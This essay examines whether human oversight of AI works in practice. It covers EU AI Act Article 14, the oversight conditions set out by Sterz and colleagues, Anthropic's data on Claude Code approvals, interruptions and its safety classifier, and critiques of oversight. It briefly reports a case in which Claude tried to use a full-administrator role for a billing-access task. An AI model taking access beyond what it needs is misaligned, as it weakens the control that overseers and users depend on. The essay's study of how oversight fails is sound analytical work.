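The most detailed claim is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or ignore the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The system must enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weak requirement because people can know about the bias and still give in to it. All of these duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

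Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The amending regulation, published by the Council of the EU, cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

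Companies often claim that AI does the work and a person makes the final decision. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how agents at Adobe build and check web pages for more than 90 countries, then hand the finished changes to engineers for review. At Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, agents work overnight and return code for review by morning. These descriptions show that engineers act last, but not how closely they review the work or how often they send it back.

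After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But in the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement as covering only "major" military actions and the launch of major operations. Under the narrower description, a person might order an operation and let AI choose the targets.

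The Chinese account is broader. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", without singling out military decisions. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. A human who is "involved" might plan a strike, have ten seconds to approve one that AI proposes, or only hear about it afterwards.

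### Four conditions for effective oversight

To judge such claims, we need to know what an overseer must be able to do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It argues that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions, most of which have a counterpart in Article 14.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Closest requirements in Article 14 |
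|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Enough knowledge of the situation to recognize a risk and know what would reduce it | Know the system's limits, interpret its output, be aware of automation bias |
| Power | A real ability to change the system or its effects | Override the output, stop the system |
| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive, choose an action and carry it out | Override the output, stop the system, be aware of automation bias |
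| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | Almost none |

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much of each condition is enough depends on the setting. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For an AI tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough if the overseer can disregard a ranking and report the problem.

An overseer needs all four conditions, so small weaknesses in each add up. If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

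The team also argues that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. It follows that someone who signs off on a decision they could neither understand nor change isn't morally responsible for it, even if their employer says they are.

### Does the overseer understand what is happening?

Expertise helps most with this condition. Experienced doctors, for example, resisted wrong AI findings better than beginners did, though not always well. A company that claims a person makes the final decision should therefore be able to say what that person knows about the subject.

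An overseer who knows the subject and the system may also need to know what went into the system. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14 requires people to understand a system's output but doesn't mention its input. For example, a loan officer may interpret a low credit score correctly without noticing that someone left a zero off the applicant's income.

People also find it harder to notice what an AI has left out than to judge what it has included, as with the topics missing from GPT-4's list in the policy study. This is a problem for a tool that Sterz and colleagues suggest, which would select the outputs a person should review. In hiring, the tool could set aside applicants whom the AI had clearly treated fairly, leaving the overseer more time for the others. But if it set someone aside wrongly, the overseer would never see the case. Checking a random sample of the applicants set aside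 would help.

Homogenization is even harder for an individual overseer to detect. Suppose 50 officials at a research agency each use the same model to help choose ten projects. Each official may read every proposal carefully and find the model's reasons convincing. If the model slightly favours familiar topics, the agency could still end up funding 500 similar projects, although no single decision looks wrong. To notice the pattern, somebody would have to compare decisions across officials, which officials don't do when they approve their own projects.

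### Can the overseer change the outcome?

People can usually refuse an AI's output, but this gives them less control than steering it. The supporter of the new tax in the first section can throw away a draft that is too lukewarm, but the next one will be much the same unless they change the request or edit or write the text themselves. A right of refusal may be all the power an overseer needs over a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to freeze a bank account, but for a report or a computer program it only prevents the worst results.

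Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which seem to give people influence but make no real difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The human reviewers in the October 2026 story experiment had something close to a pseudo-option, because the model often didn't follow their advice. They still felt they had contributed, so an overseer's sense of influence is poor evidence of actual influence.

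People have more control over an agent's plan than over how the agent carries it out, since users of Claude Code made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. Control also depends on whether a person notices a mistake in time to undo it. An hour later, they can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't recall an email to a customer. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most of the agent actions Anthropic examined were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible.

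### Attention and motives

An overseer who understands the system and can stop it must also be attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If almost nothing happens, a normal person's mind will wander. This problem gets worse as the system gets better. Someone who checks 200 outputs a day sees four mistakes a day if the system is wrong once in 50 outputs, but only one a week if it is wrong once in 1,000. It is then quite rational to do something else instead, and if this has no bad consequences for a long time, it can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

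The experiments on anchoring and automation bias probably understate this danger, because a person who answers a few dozen questions in a laboratory hasn't spent months checking output and finding nothing wrong.

Motives also affect how much control a person exercises. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interviews and also make sure that the AI ranking them is fair. If correcting an unfair ranking means inviting people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Most people who use a chatbot at work face a milder version of this conflict, because they want to finish the task and are also the only ones checking it. This may be one reason so many participants in the Argentine experiment pasted in whole AI-written texts. The experiment with a bonus for originality showed that incentives can change such behaviour.

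Holding overseers accountable can improve or weaken oversight. People may pay closer attention if they have to justify their decisions. But if they have to write a report only when they overrule the AI, the easiest course is never to overrule it. Badly designed jobs can also lead some people to override outputs just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, suggests that overseers are more likely to have intentions that fit their role if their work is motivating and satisfying, though designers can't do much about an overseer with bad intentions.

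### What experienced users do with an agent

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes the main results of a February 2026 Anthropic study of how much independence people give the company's agents. New users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from about 5% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) to about 9%.

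Anthropic attributes the results to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Digital Watch also reads the results as a sign that users develop a better sense of when to intervene as their trust grows. Similarly, a manager who has worked with someone for a year checks less of their work and may notice more of the mistakes that matter.

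The same figures are compatible with growing complacency. Suppose users interrupt 21% of turns when approval is automatic and 1% when it isn't, and that neither rate changes with experience. If sessions have equal numbers of turns, new users will interrupt 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5% of turns overall, and experienced users 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9%. These results match the study's figures even though nobody has become more alert.

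To choose between the two readings, we would need to know how often Claude did something that called for an interruption. If Claude went wrong in 10% of everyone's turns and people interrupted only when they should, experienced users would have caught 90% of the problems. If experienced users set harder tasks and Claude went wrong in 30% of their turns, they would have caught only 30% of the problems. The published figures include interruptions but not the problems that people missed.

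Only some interruptions are corrections. In 32% of cases, people gave Claude missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. If these proportions are the same for new and experienced users, people interrupt to correct Claude or add context in about 1.6% of new users' turns and 2.9% of experienced users' turns.

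The comparison with new users has other weaknesses. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some people may simply have changed the setting once they found it. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may differ from beginners in many ways besides experience.

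Human oversight was also less common on complex tasks. When agents acted through Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of their actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, involved some human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic had to analyse these actions one at a time and couldn't reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences, so an action that looked harmless may have been part of a risky series.

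Claude started some of the oversight itself by stopping to ask questions. On complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Such questions can give people a say when it matters most, but only if the model identifies those moments, and it doesn't ask when it is confident in a wrong answer.

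### What an approval is worth

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that users reject many of Claude's plans but approve almost all of its individual actions, and that reviewers in a controlled test stopped few harmful actions. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if 99 out of 100 actions are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99 of them.

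Other behaviour suggests that many people find permission requests a nuisance. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that it no longer asks most individual users and teams to approve each action. A separate AI classifier now checks every action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's environment. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The February figures on approval therefore come from an arrangement that many people no longer use.

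In Anthropic's data from real use, the classifier did better than manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because users chose their own mode, the sample contains only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also benefits if people let its agents run longer. Still, its figures on approvals reflect badly on its earlier product, which asked people to approve requests as a safeguard.

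### Do people and AI decide better together?

On average, experiments don't support the assumption, made by some supporters of human oversight, that a person and an AI will make better decisions together than either would alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen score from the better of the two would beat a randomly chosen score from the combination about 56% of the time.

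The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two worked better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. Perhaps people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something had significantly better results.

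This is awkward for oversight, because organizations often adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff. Sterz and colleagues point out the irony that the people whose errors the system was meant to avoid then supervise it. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI systems in them are far weaker than current ones. As models improve, people will outperform them on fewer tasks, and the average loss from adding a person could grow.

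However, the meta-analysis measured average performance, and an overseer can reduce risk without improving that. Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and five of those mistakes are dangerous. A person who checks its work might overrule some correct decisions, raising the total to 70 mistakes, but catch four of the dangerous ones. The person and the AI together would have worse average performance than the AI alone, but the oversight would still be well worth having. Researchers would have to count dangerous mistakes separately to know whether real overseers reduce risk in this way.

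### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green, the best-known critic of oversight rules, examined 41 policy documents from around the world for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as Article 22 of the EU's data protection law does. Others stress that officials must keep their discretion.

Green's main objection, as Sterz and colleagues summarize it, is that there is little evidence people can do what these rules expect. People follow wrong outputs and overrule correct ones. Attempts to help, such as training or showing how confident the system is, have had inconsistent results. A ban on "solely" automated decisions offers little protection if an official can satisfy it by clicking "approve".

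Green also argues that the rules can do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. A city council that would never let a program cut people's benefits by itself might agree to one that only makes recommendations, even if caseworkers follow nearly all of them. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, makes a similar complaint: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

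The person said to be in control may also suffer, by taking the blame for a system they barely control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Green wants institutions to take more responsibility, so that an agency would need evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring oversight to be effective, not just requiring a person to be present. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A hospital, for example, decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour, and a warning from the software's developer can't make up for a schedule that allows 20 seconds per scan.

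### How might oversight work better?

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but warn against giving up on oversight before defining what would make it effective. They cite cases in which people did spot errors by automated systems, and a promising way to divide the work. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. People who chose from such sets were more accurate on certain tasks. The method also lets them focus on the doubtful cases, but nobody checks the single answers, which may be wrong.

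Another reply to Green is that people should oversee goals and plans instead of single actions. This fits how people already divide the work with agents. A plan is also short enough to read properly, and an expert can judge it without knowing every command the agent will run.

However, people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have seen a danger in it. A good plan can also go wrong in its details. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up access for viewing billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The plan was reasonable, so only a check on the action itself could reveal the problem.

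The classifier caught that one. Oversight of plans therefore seems to depend on automatic checks of the actions, so the user has to trust another model that they don't oversee. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People might review these changes more carefully if they rarely have to, but that needs testing.

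Some kinds of training could also help. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors during training became better at spotting such errors later. This may work better than general teaching about AI, which wasn't enough to protect the physicians in Pakistan. A radiologist who has seen 30 examples of harmless blood vessels that the software mistakes for aneurysms knows what to look for, at least until an update changes which mistakes the software makes.

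Another proposal is for overseers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. They could still change a correct answer afterwards, but the record would show where they had disagreed with the AI, so that someone else could review those cases. The main drawback is the extra work. A doctor can read a scan before seeing the software's result, but a programmer can't write 3,000 lines of code just to compare them with the agent's version. Writing down in advance what a good result must contain would take less work.

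Independence matters just as much when two people check the same output, as Article 14 requires for biometric matches. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 40% of the false matches they see. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm a false match only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the same resemblances fool both of them, they will both confirm 40% of false matches, and the second checker will catch no errors that the first missed. Article 14 requires the two to verify the match "separately", but both may start from the same match on the screen, which could bias them toward the same answer.

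Institutions could test how well any of these arrangements works by planting known errors and counting how many the overseers catch. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The method would need care with AI, because overseers who expect planted errors may be more alert than usual, and real errors may be subtler than invented ones. But a company that says a person makes the final decision could then report how many of 100 serious planted errors its reviewers stopped.
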